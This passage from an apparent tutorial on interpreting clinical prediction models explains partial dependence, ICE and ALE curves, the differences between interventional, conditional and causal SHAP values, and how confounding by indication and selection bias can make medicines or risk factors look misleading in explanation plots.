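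In the two-feature model, the ICE curve for age rises from 10% to 20% for a patient with normal blood pressure and from 20% to 40% for a patient with high blood pressure. The average rises by 15 points, which matches neither patient, but it doubles, as both patients' predictions do. Friedman showed that partial dependence fully describes a feature's effect if the model is either a sum or a product of a function of that feature and a function of the others. The example model is a product, so the partial dependence curve gives the correct ratio for every patient but not the correct difference.

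With real data, ICE curves start at many different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Centred ICE removes these differences by subtracting each curve's own height at a reference value x*:

centred ICE(x) = f(x, zᵢ) − f(x*, zᵢ)

Goldstein and colleagues found the curves easiest to read when the reference value x* is the lowest or highest observed value. If x* is the lowest, all the curves start at zero and their heights show how much the prediction has changed from there. Wright and colleagues used centred curves for resting blood pressure in a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts heart disease. Above a blood pressure of 100, the predicted risk fell for some patients and rose for others, and above 130 it rose for most.

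Marking each patient's real value with a dot on their curve also helps, because the rest of the curve shows predictions for altered records. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a random forest predicting diabetes among 332 Pima Indians. The highest curves for skin thickness belonged mainly to younger people, and the dots showed that the effect of thick skin on those people's predictions was an extrapolation.

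### Reading level, slope, flat stretches and jumps

Padmanabhan and colleagues give a typical curve for ST depression, a change in the heart tracing during exercise, measured in millimetres. Their model is a random forest trained on 1,189 heart disease records. The average predicted risk rises gradually up to 2 mm, then steeply, and levels off at about 70% above 3 mm.

The 70% level is what the average prediction would be if every patient in the data had severe ST depression. It is not the predicted risk of the patients who do have it, who probably differ in other ways too. The slope between two values is the average change in the prediction per unit of the feature. When comparing features, readers should check the vertical axes first, because software often scales each panel separately, and a curve that moves from 14% to 16% can then look as steep as one that moves from 10% to 60%.

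A flat stretch means the average prediction doesn't change over that range. The model may not use the feature there, or opposite effects in different patients may cancel out. In tree models, the curve is always flat beyond the last cut-off, because no further split can change the prediction. A plateau at the far end may therefore mean only that too few patients had values there for the algorithm to split again.

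Jumps are common in the curves of tree models because each split produces a step. A jump may not mark a clinical threshold, since its exact position depends on which patients were in the training data. One check is whether other algorithms produce the same jump. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) fitted three algorithms to house prices in 506 areas of Boston and concluded that prices were insensitive to air pollution below a certain level and dropped at that level. One of the three curves behaved oddly near that level. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or came from other differences between the areas.

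### The ends of the range

In Wright and colleagues' heart disease model, the partial dependence for age falls between 30 and 43, which would mean that risk declines as people approach middle age. They give two reasons not to believe this. The dataset has only 270 patients, few of them under 40 or over 70, and its younger patients had more heart disease than young people in general, probably because of how the study selected them. Recruiting more patients in the same way would make the curve steadier but would not remove the selection bias.

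A partial dependence curve doesn't show where training data is scarce. Every point is an average over all the patients, so the line can look as smooth at age 30 as at 55, even though the model had few patients near 30 to learn from. Friedman therefore marked the deciles of the feature along the axis, dividing the patients into tenths. Beyond the outermost mark at each end, the curve's shape depends on what the model learned from a tenth of the patients.

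### How the grid, the patients and the scale change the picture

A coarse grid can hide a jump in predictions. If predictions jump at age 70 and the grid has points only at 60 and 80, the plot shows a steady rise over 20 years. An early Python function for these curves, scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.partial_dependence.partial_dependence*, defaulted to 100 points between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out the sparse ends. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common recommendation to space the grid by quantiles, which puts more points where there are more patients. This suits skewed measurements such as creatinine, for which an evenly spaced grid puts many of its points at values that only a few very ill people have.

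The choice of patients matters because they supply the values of the other features. In a clinic where 90% of patients have high blood pressure, the partial dependence for age in the two-feature model rises from 19% to 38%, an increase of 19 points instead of 15. In a model without interactions, the choice of patients would change only the level of the curve.

Software can override the analyst's choice of patients. For tree models, Friedman's shortcut avoids creating altered records. It walks down each tree as the original TreeSHAP does, so its weights come from the training patients. According to scikit-learn's *Partial dependence plots*, the patients an analyst supplies with this method determine only the grid, and the averages always come from the training data. An analyst who asked for the clinic's curve would get the training population's curve without noticing.

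Analysts also disagree about whether to average over the training patients or over others. Heiß and colleagues compared the two on artificial data, where they knew the true curves. Using the training data added no noticeable bias, even when the model overfitted, while using a smaller held-out sample made the curves more variable. For models that overfitted, it often worked best to fit five models by cross-validation, each on four-fifths of the data, compute each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and average the five curves.

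Like SHAP values, partial dependence curves can be in probability or log-odds. In log-odds, the partial dependence for age in the two-feature model rises from −1.79 to −0.90. Converting these averages to probabilities gives 14.3% and 29.0%, not the 15% and 30% that come from averaging the probabilities directly. The ICE curves of a logistic regression without interaction terms are parallel in log-odds but not in probability, where the size of a change depends on the patient's starting risk.

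### Uncertainty bands

Heiß and colleagues divide the error of a partial dependence curve into bias, variation from which training sample the model was fitted to, and variation from averaging over a limited number of patients. A band around a published curve may cover only the last.

To compute that narrow band, the analyst finds the standard error at each grid value by dividing the standard deviation of the ICE curves' heights by the square root of the number of patients. In the two-feature model with everyone's age set to over 70, half the predictions are 20% and half are 40%, so the standard deviation is 10 points. With 100 patients, the standard error is 1 point and a 95% band runs from about 28% to 32%. The rise in the curve is more certain. Individual predictions rise by 10 or 20 points, with a standard deviation of 5, so the standard error of the rise is half a point. In a model without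 interactions, every prediction rises by the same amount, so this error is zero even with ten patients.

A band that narrow treats the model as fixed. To include the variation from training, the analyst refits the model on several resampled training sets and draws a curve for each. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* calls the combined variation "learner uncertainty". It computes the band from the mean and variance of the curves, using a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for k refits. Resampled training sets share many patients, so the refitted models resemble each other more than models trained on new patients would, which makes the band too narrow unless it is corrected for this overlap.

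The difference between the two bands can be large. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) compares them for a model that predicts students' mathematics grades from features including their grades in Portuguese, and attributes most of the uncertainty to the model. The wider band also shows that the curve could be far off for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17. In one of Heiß and colleagues' simulations, with a tuned XGBoost model and 1,250 records, differences between fitted models accounted for about 96% of the variance of a curve averaged over the training data. Before trusting a narrow band in a clinical paper, readers therefore need to know whether the authors refitted the model to compute it.

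Even the wider band leaves out bias, because every refit can repeat the same mistake. Heiß and colleagues also tested tuned XGBoost models on data with two strongly correlated features. For one of these features, with curves averaged over held-out data, variance made up only about 4% of the squared error and nearly all the rest was bias. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* states that its wider band requires the algorithm to be right on average over training sets, an assumption nobody can test. The choice of algorithm adds further uncertainty. When Zhao and Hastie used three algorithms to predict the fuel economy of cars, the curves for acceleration differed even in their trend.

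### When the curve has a causal reading

Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence matches Judea Pearl's 1993 back-door adjustment, which gives the average outcome if we set a variable to x for everyone. The adjustment takes the average outcome among people who have the value x and the same other characteristics z, then averages over z in the whole population. Changing a patient's record is different from changing the patient, but the partial dependence curve shows this causal effect if the model's predictions equal the true average outcomes and the other features meet two conditions.

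For the curve to show the chosen feature's causal effect, none of the model's other features can be a direct or indirect effect of that feature. The other features must also block every "back-door path", which usually means accounting for every common cause of the chosen feature and the outcome. In the Indonesian study of insulin and kidney disease, diabetes severity is one such cause.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram and check the two conditions, and a suitable plot. Testing on held-out patients can show whether the model predicts well, but the diagram has to come from knowledge of the subject, not from the model. In the housing example, they had to assume that air pollution does not affect any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those features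 block every back-door path. They call such assumptions their own subjective judgement.

Clinical models often break the first condition because many of their features affect one another. Obesity, for instance, raises blood pressure and blood glucose. If all three are in the model, the curve for body mass index holds the other two fixed and so leaves out the harm that obesity does through them. In the two-feature model, suppose the predictions are the true risks, nothing else confounds them, and ageing is why 80% of older patients and only 20% of younger ones have high blood pressure. The total effect of being over 70 is then 24 points, but the partial dependence rises by only 15. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proposes drawing separate curves for total and direct effects, based on an explicit causal model, and shows that the two can differ in kind as well as size.

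Removing blood pressure from the model would help with the curve for body mass index but could distort the curve for a blood pressure drug, because blood pressure before treatment influences both who gets the drug and who has a stroke. The conditions for a causal reading have to be met separately for each feature that someone wants to read causally, and meeting them for one feature may violate them for another.

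The second condition is also hard to meet, because hospital records often lack good measures of frailty, disease severity or smoking, all of which can affect both treatment and outcome. Adding every available feature does not solve this, because adjusting for a shared effect of two variables can create an association between them. Zhao and Hastie note that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect these issues, and recommend using the curves to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing these in a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

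## Correlated features: explaining the model or explaining the data

Features in patient records are often correlated. For example, most people who take insulin have a diabetes diagnosis code, and people with a high body mass index usually have a large waist. A model may use one feature of such a pair and ignore the other, and explanation methods differ in how they then divide the credit between the two.

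Of the two main versions of SHAP, interventional SHAP ignores correlation between features when it fills in a patient's unknown features, while conditional SHAP takes it into account. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

### A model that ignores the diabetes code

Suppose 100 patients have two recorded features, a diabetes code and an insulin prescription.

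| | Insulin | No insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code | 16 | 4 |
| No diabetes code | 4 | 76 |

The model uses only insulin. It predicts a risk of 10% for patients who don't take insulin and 30% for those who do. Since 20 of the 100 patients take insulin, the average prediction is 14%. The model predicts 30% for a patient with both the code and insulin, so the SHAP values of the two features must add up to 16 percentage points.

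In both versions of SHAP, the expected prediction is 14% if we know nothing about this patient and 30% if we know about the insulin, whether or not we also know about the code. The versions differ only in the expected prediction if we know about the code but not the insulin.

Interventional SHAP fills in the insulin entry from all 100 patients, 20% of whom take insulin, whether or not the code is known. The expected prediction is therefore 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14% with or without the code. Knowing that the patient takes insulin raises it by 16 points, whether we learn this before or after the code, so insulin gets 16 points and the code gets 0.

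Conditional SHAP fills in the insulin entry from the 20 patients who have the code, 16 of whom take insulin. The expected prediction is now 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26%. If we learn about the code first, it adds 12 points and insulin adds the remaining 4. If we learn about the insulin first, it adds all 16 and the code adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives insulin (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 and the code (12 + 0) / 2 = 6.

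The same steps give the values for the other patients:

| Patient | Number | Prediction | Interventional: insulin | Interventional: code | Conditional: insulin | Conditional: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and insulin | 16 | 30% | +16 | 0 | +10 | +6 |
| Insulin only | 4 | 30% | +16 | 0 | +17.5 | −1.5 |
| Code only | 4 | 10% | −4 | 0 | −10 | +6 |
| Neither | 76 | 10% | −4 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

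In a summary plot of the interventional values, every dot in the code's row is at zero. In a plot of the conditional values, the row has red dots at +6 and blue dots at −1.5, like the row of any feature that raises the prediction. The code's mean absolute SHAP value is 2.4 points, more than half of insulin's 4.6. A reader could not tell from this plot that deleting the code from every record would leave all the predictions unchanged.

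The 6 points still mean that if we knew only that a patient had the code, we should expect this model to give them a higher prediction than average. But they don't show that patients with the code have more events, because neither version of SHAP uses the recorded outcomes.

### Chen and colleagues' three experiments

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same pattern in a mortality model. They used data on 25,535 people from the 1999–2014 rounds of NHANES, the US health survey, to predict death within five years with a linear model of four features: age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so interventional SHAP gave it no importance. When they included it among the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some importance because it is correlated with features the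 model uses. This reduced the importance assigned to the other features.

Conditional SHAP values therefore depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues suggest this can help detect bias when a developer leaves out a sensitive feature but the model still relies on it indirectly, through correlated features. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find those features.

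Interventional SHAP values matched the model's coefficients, but some of those coefficients would make poor medical advice. The plot accurately showed that higher blood pressure and a larger waist both lowered predicted mortality in this model.

Their second experiment used a logistic regression to predict default on loans from an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the definition, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value equals the change that this replacement makes. The experiment shows that interventional values suit someone who wants to know what would change the model's output, but it is not independent evidence that they are better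 in general.

The third experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because one of the 40 that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene that it had kept.

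A researcher choosing genes for laboratory tests would prefer the longer list, but the same mechanism gives credit to genes that do nothing. Chen and colleagues got about as good a result by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which tends to share weight among correlated features, and using interventional SHAP. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Interventional SHAP has been called "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". In *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) object that the second label is too strong. Conditional SHAP explains changes in the model's output, so it will not reliably recover a relationship between a feature and the outcome that the model has missed.

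### The case for ignoring correlation

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version by treating the model as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output. Interventional SHAP measures what an input does by setting it to a value and leaving the other inputs distributed as they were. This requires no knowledge of how diabetes, insulin and diagnosis codes affect one another in real life. The name "interventional" can mislead clinicians, because the intervention changes an entry in the model's input, not the patient's treatment.

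Conditional SHAP can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients. The lasso kept only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP gave credit to the other seven as well. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude from these values that it does.

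They also found the conditional version hard to estimate. The most direct method averages the predictions for patients who share the known values exactly. But if no other patient in the data has the same age, weight or creatinine, fixing any one of these values leaves only that patient. The first feature fixed gets all the credit, so averaging over all the orders gives every feature the same SHAP value, regardless of the model. Analysts can average over similar patients instead, but the SHAP values then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

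### The case for respecting correlation

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) defines the true SHAP value using the conditional expectation, because this is the best guess at the prediction, by squared error, when only some of the features are known. The paper extends Kernel SHAP to estimate this expectation in several ways, for example by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

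In one of their simulations, with ten correlated and skewed features, ordinary Kernel SHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method. They also explained an XGBoost model of mortgage default, adding up the values within groups of correlated features. Even with this grouping, the group that raised one customer's predicted probability most under their method lowered it most under ordinary Kernel SHAP.

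Simulations cannot settle whether conditional or interventional values are the right choice, because each side measures error against its own definition. The experiments show only how well software estimates a chosen quantity. Aas and colleagues took the conditional values as the truth. Janzing and colleagues found the interventional version more accurate in experiments with linear models, but they defined the truth as each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional value.

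*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes a different argument. As Ter-Minassian and colleagues summarise it, a developer can rewrite an unfair model to use features correlated with the sensitive feature without changing its predictions for real people. This can change the interventional values greatly but leaves the conditional values nearly unchanged.

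Suppose that in the insulin example, the code and insulin always occurred together, in 20 patients. A model that used only insulin and one that used only the code would make the same predictions for all 100 patients. For a patient with both, interventional SHAP would give all 16 points to insulin in the first model and to the code in the second. Conditional SHAP would give 8 to each feature in both models.

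The conditional answer is reasonable as long as the two features keep occurring together. But if a hospital changes its coding rules, the model that uses the code will make different predictions and the other will not. Interventional SHAP shows which model is at risk, so it is more useful for anyone maintaining the model.

### The case against both

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". The conditional version requires the analyst to model how all the features are related and to decide which features count as players. The paper shows that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the Shapley values of every feature.

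Suppose the hospital database stores the diabetes code twice, once for the ward and once for billing. For the patient with both the code and insulin, insulin now comes first in only a third of the orders. It adds 16 points in those orders and 4 in the rest, so its conditional SHAP value falls from 10 to 8. The two copies of the code get 4 points each, so their total equals insulin's value, even though insulin is the only feature the model uses.

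Interventional SHAP gives both copies zero, but it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with two features and their product as a third. Filling in the product independently of the other two creates mathematically impossible records. A clinical model that includes height, weight and body mass index has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial records that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair.

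Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. Their objections are weaker when the aim is only to learn whether a model's output depends on a particular input. An analyst can use interventional SHAP for this, then check directly that the result does not come from impossible records.

### What happens with implausible patients

Partial dependence curves create the same kind of records. To compute the partial dependence for insulin, we set the entry to "yes" for all 100 patients. The average then includes 80 records with insulin and no diabetes code, although only 4 patients have that combination.

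This does no harm for the model that uses only insulin, whose curve correctly rises from 10% to 30%. Now suppose a more flexible model uses both features and predicts risk separately for patients with insulin and no code. It learns that prediction from only four patients. If two of them had the event, the model might predict 50% for this group, with its other predictions unchanged. The partial dependence at "yes" would then be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 50 = 46%. If none of the four had the event and the model predicted 0%, the partial dependence would be 6%, lower than the 10% at "no".

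Two patients' outcomes therefore determine whether insulin appears to raise the average prediction by 36 points or lower it by 4. The average prediction for the 20 patients who actually take insulin varies much less, from 34% in one case to 24% in the other.

Interventional SHAP is affected too, even for common patients. In the model that predicts 50% for the rare group, the prediction for a patient with both the code and insulin is still 30%. But insulin's SHAP value rises from 16 to 23.6 percentage points and the code's falls from 0 to −8.4, because the calculation combines this patient's insulin entry with the absence of the code in other patients.

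*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) calls this problem extrapolation, because the model has to predict in regions where it had little or no training data. For example, if a model includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy entries produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Tree models do badly in regions without data because every possible record ends up in some leaf, even if no similar patient was in the training set. The prediction then comes from the patients in that leaf, who may differ greatly from the altered record. In one simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two strongly correlated features. A random forest learned this approximately where there was data, but elsewhere its predictions also varied with the irrelevant feature.

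In a larger simulation, five of ten features had the same true effect, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger true effect. Linear regression kept the correct ranking because the true relationship was linear, so extending its straight lines beyond the data still gave accurate predictions. The distortion required both correlated features and a flexible model, which are often found together in clinical work.

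Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the feature, or shuffling a feature only in ways that preserve its relationship to the others. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also proposes restricted methods that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. For a single suspicious combination, it is simpler to test the model on that combination directly. A safety reviewer may well want to know that the model predicts 50% for patients with insulin and no code, but should see that prediction alongside the number of such patients rather than averaged with other predictions.

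### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) are an alternative to the partial dependence curve. Apley (2016) introduced them in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* to avoid most of the extrapolation. The method changes each patient's value for a feature only slightly, so that the altered record still resembles a real patient.

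To compute an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve for systolic blood pressure, an analyst divides its range into intervals. For the patients between 120 and 130 mmHg, the analyst runs the model with blood pressure set to 130 and again at 120, keeps their other features unchanged, and averages the differences between the two predictions. The analyst repeats this for every interval, then adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. If the intervals are 120 to 130, 130 to 140 and 140 to 150, and the average changes are 1, 2 and 4 points, the curve has heights of 0, 1, 3 and 7 at the four boundaries. Finally, the analyst shifts the whole curve so that its average over the patients is zero.

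With interval boundaries b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, and nₖ patients in interval k, the curve at boundary bₘ is

ALE(bₘ) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [ f(bₖ, zᵢ) − f(bₖ₋₁, zᵢ) ] − constant

The outer sum runs over intervals 1 to m, and the inner sum runs over the patients in interval k. As before, zᵢ stands for patient i's other features. The method needs only two predictions per patient, while partial dependence needs one per patient for each grid point.

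Plotting the average prediction among patients who actually have each value would also avoid extrapolation, but Apley and Friedman both reject this because it mixes in the effects of correlated features such as age. ALE removes most of this mixing because it compares each patient with a slightly altered copy of the same age.

On an accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, zero on the vertical axis is the average, not an absence of risk. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses ALE with 20 quantile-based intervals. Its model predicts survival time, so the curve's height is a contribution to the log relative hazard.

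ALE curves can mislead when correlated features also interact. Suppose a model ignores blood pressure in people under 50 and adds 2 points per 10 mmHg in older people. Suppose also that most of the younger people have low blood pressure and most of the older people have high blood pressure. The curve is then nearly flat at low pressures, where the averages come mainly from younger people, and rises at high pressures, where they come mainly from older people. This looks like a threshold effect, although the model applies the same slope at every pressure within each age group.

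Narrow ALE intervals contain few patients and make the curve noisy, while wide ones bring back extrapolation. A yes-or-no feature is the extreme case because it has only one interval. For insulin, that interval includes all 100 patients, so ALE creates the same 80 records with insulin and no code as partial dependence does, and gives the same difference. ALE therefore doesn't help with medicines recorded only as present or absent.

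Researchers have also built importance scores from ALE. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) takes this approach, arguing that marginal and conditional measures often give drastically different results for highly correlated features and that both have serious shortcomings.

### Which patients to compare with

Interventional SHAP values also depend on the background patients, as the geriatric ward example showed. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe a model that weights a cholesterol measure and a blood sugar measure equally. A patient with a value of 0 on both gets SHAP values of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, only because the cohort averages are 0.5 and 1.5.

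For the patient with both the code and insulin, the interventional SHAP value of insulin can be anything from 4 to 20 points, depending on the background:

| Background data | Average prediction | SHAP value of insulin |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 patients | 14% | +16 |
| The 20 patients with a diabetes code | 26% | +4 |
| The 80 patients without a diabetes code | 11% | +19 |
| One reference patient without insulin | 10% | +20 |

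All four values are correct. A diabetes specialist may want to know why this patient's prediction is higher than that of other patients with diabetes, and the value for that comparison is 4 points. Comparing the patient with the average over all patients is common, but Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no real case whose prediction equals that average. In this example the average is 14%, but every patient's prediction is either 10% or 30%.

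Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference patient because it makes the comparison explicit and the method has a uniqueness result. The analyst must still justify the choice. An "average patient" with 0.2 insulin prescriptions does not exist, and a healthy reference would be a poor comparison for patients in intensive care.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues show that sex, like age in the geriatric ward, gets a SHAP value of zero in an all-male population, even if the model would treat a woman differently. A zero for sex or ethnicity is therefore reassuring only if the background data includes the relevant groups.

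The size of the background also matters when it is a random sample. If 20% of a large population takes insulin, the share in a sample of 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The SHAP value of insulin is 20 points times the share of background patients without it, so its standard error is 0.8 points. With 1,000 background patients, the standard error falls to about 0.25 points. That is precise enough for most plots, but a rare condition may need many more patients or a deliberately chosen background.

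### What SHAP software computes

Many clinical papers report that they used SHAP but not which version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation in 2017, but Kernel SHAP estimates it by assuming that the features are independent, so in practice it computes the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP values should have been defined that way.

The original TreeSHAP is harder to classify because it accounts for correlation only to the extent that the trees' splits reflect it. Suppose one tree splits only on insulin and predicts 10% or 30%. Another splits first on the diabetes code and then on insulin in both branches, with the same predictions, so the two trees agree on every possible record.

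If we know only that a patient has the code, TreeSHAP averages over all patients' insulin use in the first tree and gets 14%. In the second tree, it follows the branch for patients with the code, where 16 of 20 take insulin, and gets 26%. For a patient with both features, it therefore attributes 16 percentage points to insulin and 0 to the code in the first tree, but 10 to insulin and 6 to the code in the second.

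The original TreeSHAP is therefore an unreliable estimate of either version. In Aas and colleagues' test with ten skewed features, its error against the conditional values was 1.18, the same as ordinary Kernel SHAP's.

By November 2019, according to Janzing and colleagues, the developers had changed TreeExplainer, the tree function in the Python SHAP package, to follow the interventional view. As of 2025, the function computed interventional SHAP when the analyst supplied background data and otherwise used its original method of following paths down the trees. Two analysts could therefore get different values from the same function and model if only one supplied background data. Readers need to know the function, the software version, the setting for unknown features and the background data. If a paper doesn't report these, anyone with access to the code can add a feature that the model cannot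 use and check whether it gets credit.

Analysts who want conditional values have to choose them deliberately, for example by using *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python. They also have to choose how to model the relationships between features, and the values depend on how well that model fits.

### Causal Shapley values

Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish between possible reasons for a correlation. The same 100 records could arise because diabetes leads to both the code and insulin, because a recorded diagnosis leads doctors to prescribe insulin, or because staff add the code to justify a prescription.

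*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) uses a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which, to decide whether an unknown feature changes in response to a known one. It does so only if the graph has a causal path from the known feature to the unknown one. The resulting values include indirect effects, in which one feature changes the prediction by changing another.

If recording the diagnosis code leads to insulin treatment and nothing else links the two, giving everyone the code would raise the share on insulin to 80% and the average prediction to 26%. For the patient with both, the causal Shapley values are then 10 for insulin and 6 for the code, the same as the conditional values. If diabetes leads to both the code and the prescription, or if the prescription leads to the code, adding the code would not change anyone's treatment. The causal values are then 16 for insulin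 and 0 for the code, the same as in interventional SHAP.

Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge differently, averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the code leads to insulin, we always learn about the code first, so the code gets 12 points and insulin gets 4. This method gives most of the credit to the root cause, which may suit events with a clear order in time.

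Heskes and colleagues warn that these asymmetric values are sensitive to the assumed order of the features. They describe a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present. When the output is 1, each feature gets a value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that one feature comes before the other, even with no effect between them, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4.

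Instead of specifying a complete graph, the analyst can put the features into ordered groups, such as age and sex, then diagnoses, then treatments, and state for each group whether its correlations come from a hidden common cause or from the features affecting one another. *shapr* supports both methods, but the user has to supply this information. Even a rough order is hard to defend for many clinical features. For example, kidney disease can raise blood pressure, and high blood pressure can damage the kidneys.

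Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend causal versions of Shapley values for justifying a clinical decision, but advise against them when doctors don't know enough to draw the causal graph, because the method can force the explanation to fit the assumed causes. Even with a correct graph of the features, the result is not a causal claim about the patient's outcome. If the model overstates the risk from insulin because of confounding by indication, and the code leads to more insulin use, causal Shapley values will attribute part of that overstated risk to the code.

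## When a medicine stands in for a disease

Medicines often rank high in the plots of clinical risk models because of who takes them rather than what they do. This confounding by indication can make even a harmless or helpful medicine look dangerous, and it is the likely reason insulin ranked so high in the Indonesian study of kidney disease.

A medicine, or care more generally, can influence a model's predictions in four ways:

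| What the medicine or care does | Usual effect on the prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a disease that is missing from the records | Raises it | Insulin, where nobody recorded diabetes |
| Marks severe disease | Raises it | Several chemotherapy drugs in one hospital stay |
| Works, and so prevents the outcome | Lowers it | Intensive care for pneumonia |
| Marks where or how closely staff treated the patient | Either | Heparin injections for patients confined to bed |

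One medicine can do several of these things at once, and a plot shows only the net result.

### A simulation with a known answer

Nobody knows the full causal structure behind real patient records, so it is hard to prove that a plot misleads. Carriero and colleagues therefore simulated patients from a causal graph they designed. In their graph, high blood pressure, age and diabetes directly cause kidney disease. Smoking causes kidney disease only by raising blood pressure. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. Age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely, and the data include only hospital patients.

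Carriero and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated patients, with smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin as features, but not diabetes. They tested it on another 100,000 patients. It was good by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.80 and good calibration. They then used TreeSHAP to compute SHAP values for the training patients, with a random 5,000 of them as background data.

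A causal reading of the summary plot is wrong about three of the four features. Insulin does not affect the kidneys, but it ranks first because it is the only feature that indicates diabetes. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would probably stop being important if diabetes were included as a feature.

Smoking ranks last, although it is a cause, because it adds little or no information about the risk once the model has a patient's blood pressure. The low rank does not mean that smoking is safe for the kidneys.

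Age has the wrong sign, with older patients getting lower predictions, because the data include only hospital patients. Suppose a town has 1,000 younger people, 50 of whom have kidney disease, and 1,000 older people, 100 of whom have it. Half of those with kidney disease are in hospital, whatever their age. Among everyone else, 2% of the younger people and 20% of the older people are in hospital for other reasons. The hospital then has 44 younger patients, of whom 25 (57%) have kidney disease, and 230 older patients, of whom 50 (22%) have it. Older people have twice the risk in the town but less than half the risk in the hospital. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because age and kidney disease both affect who gets into the data.

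The plot correctly describes the model, and the associations are real among these hospital patients, so the only mistake is to interpret them as causal. Carriero and colleagues designed the graph to produce these errors, so the simulation shows that they can occur in a well-performing model, but not how often they do.

Real studies have produced similar results. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of death from COVID-19, based on the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model also included lung diseases, which smoking causes. The model's developers had warned against interpreting its results causally, but policymakers at first took the finding to mean that smoking was protective, and France nearly excluded smokers from its shielding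 policies.

Selection can mislead as it did in the simulated hospital. Several models of patients with heart conditions predicted a lower risk of death for obese patients. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients who developed heart disease without being obese were more likely to have another, more dangerous cause, perhaps a genetic one, which gaining weight would not remove.

### Missing diagnoses and severe disease

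When a diagnosis is missing from the records, a medicine used to treat it can appear to raise risk substantially. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, which raises their risk of kidney disease from 10% to 30%. Half of these 200 take insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys, and nobody else does. If the records leave out diabetes, an accurate model predicts 30% for patients on insulin. The other 900 patients include 100 with diabetes, so the model predicts (100 × 30 + 800 × 10) / 900 = 12.2% for them. Insulin therefore appears to add 17.8 percentage points to the risk. Even if insulin protected the kidneys and lowered its users' risk from 30% to 25%, it would still appear to add 12.8 points.

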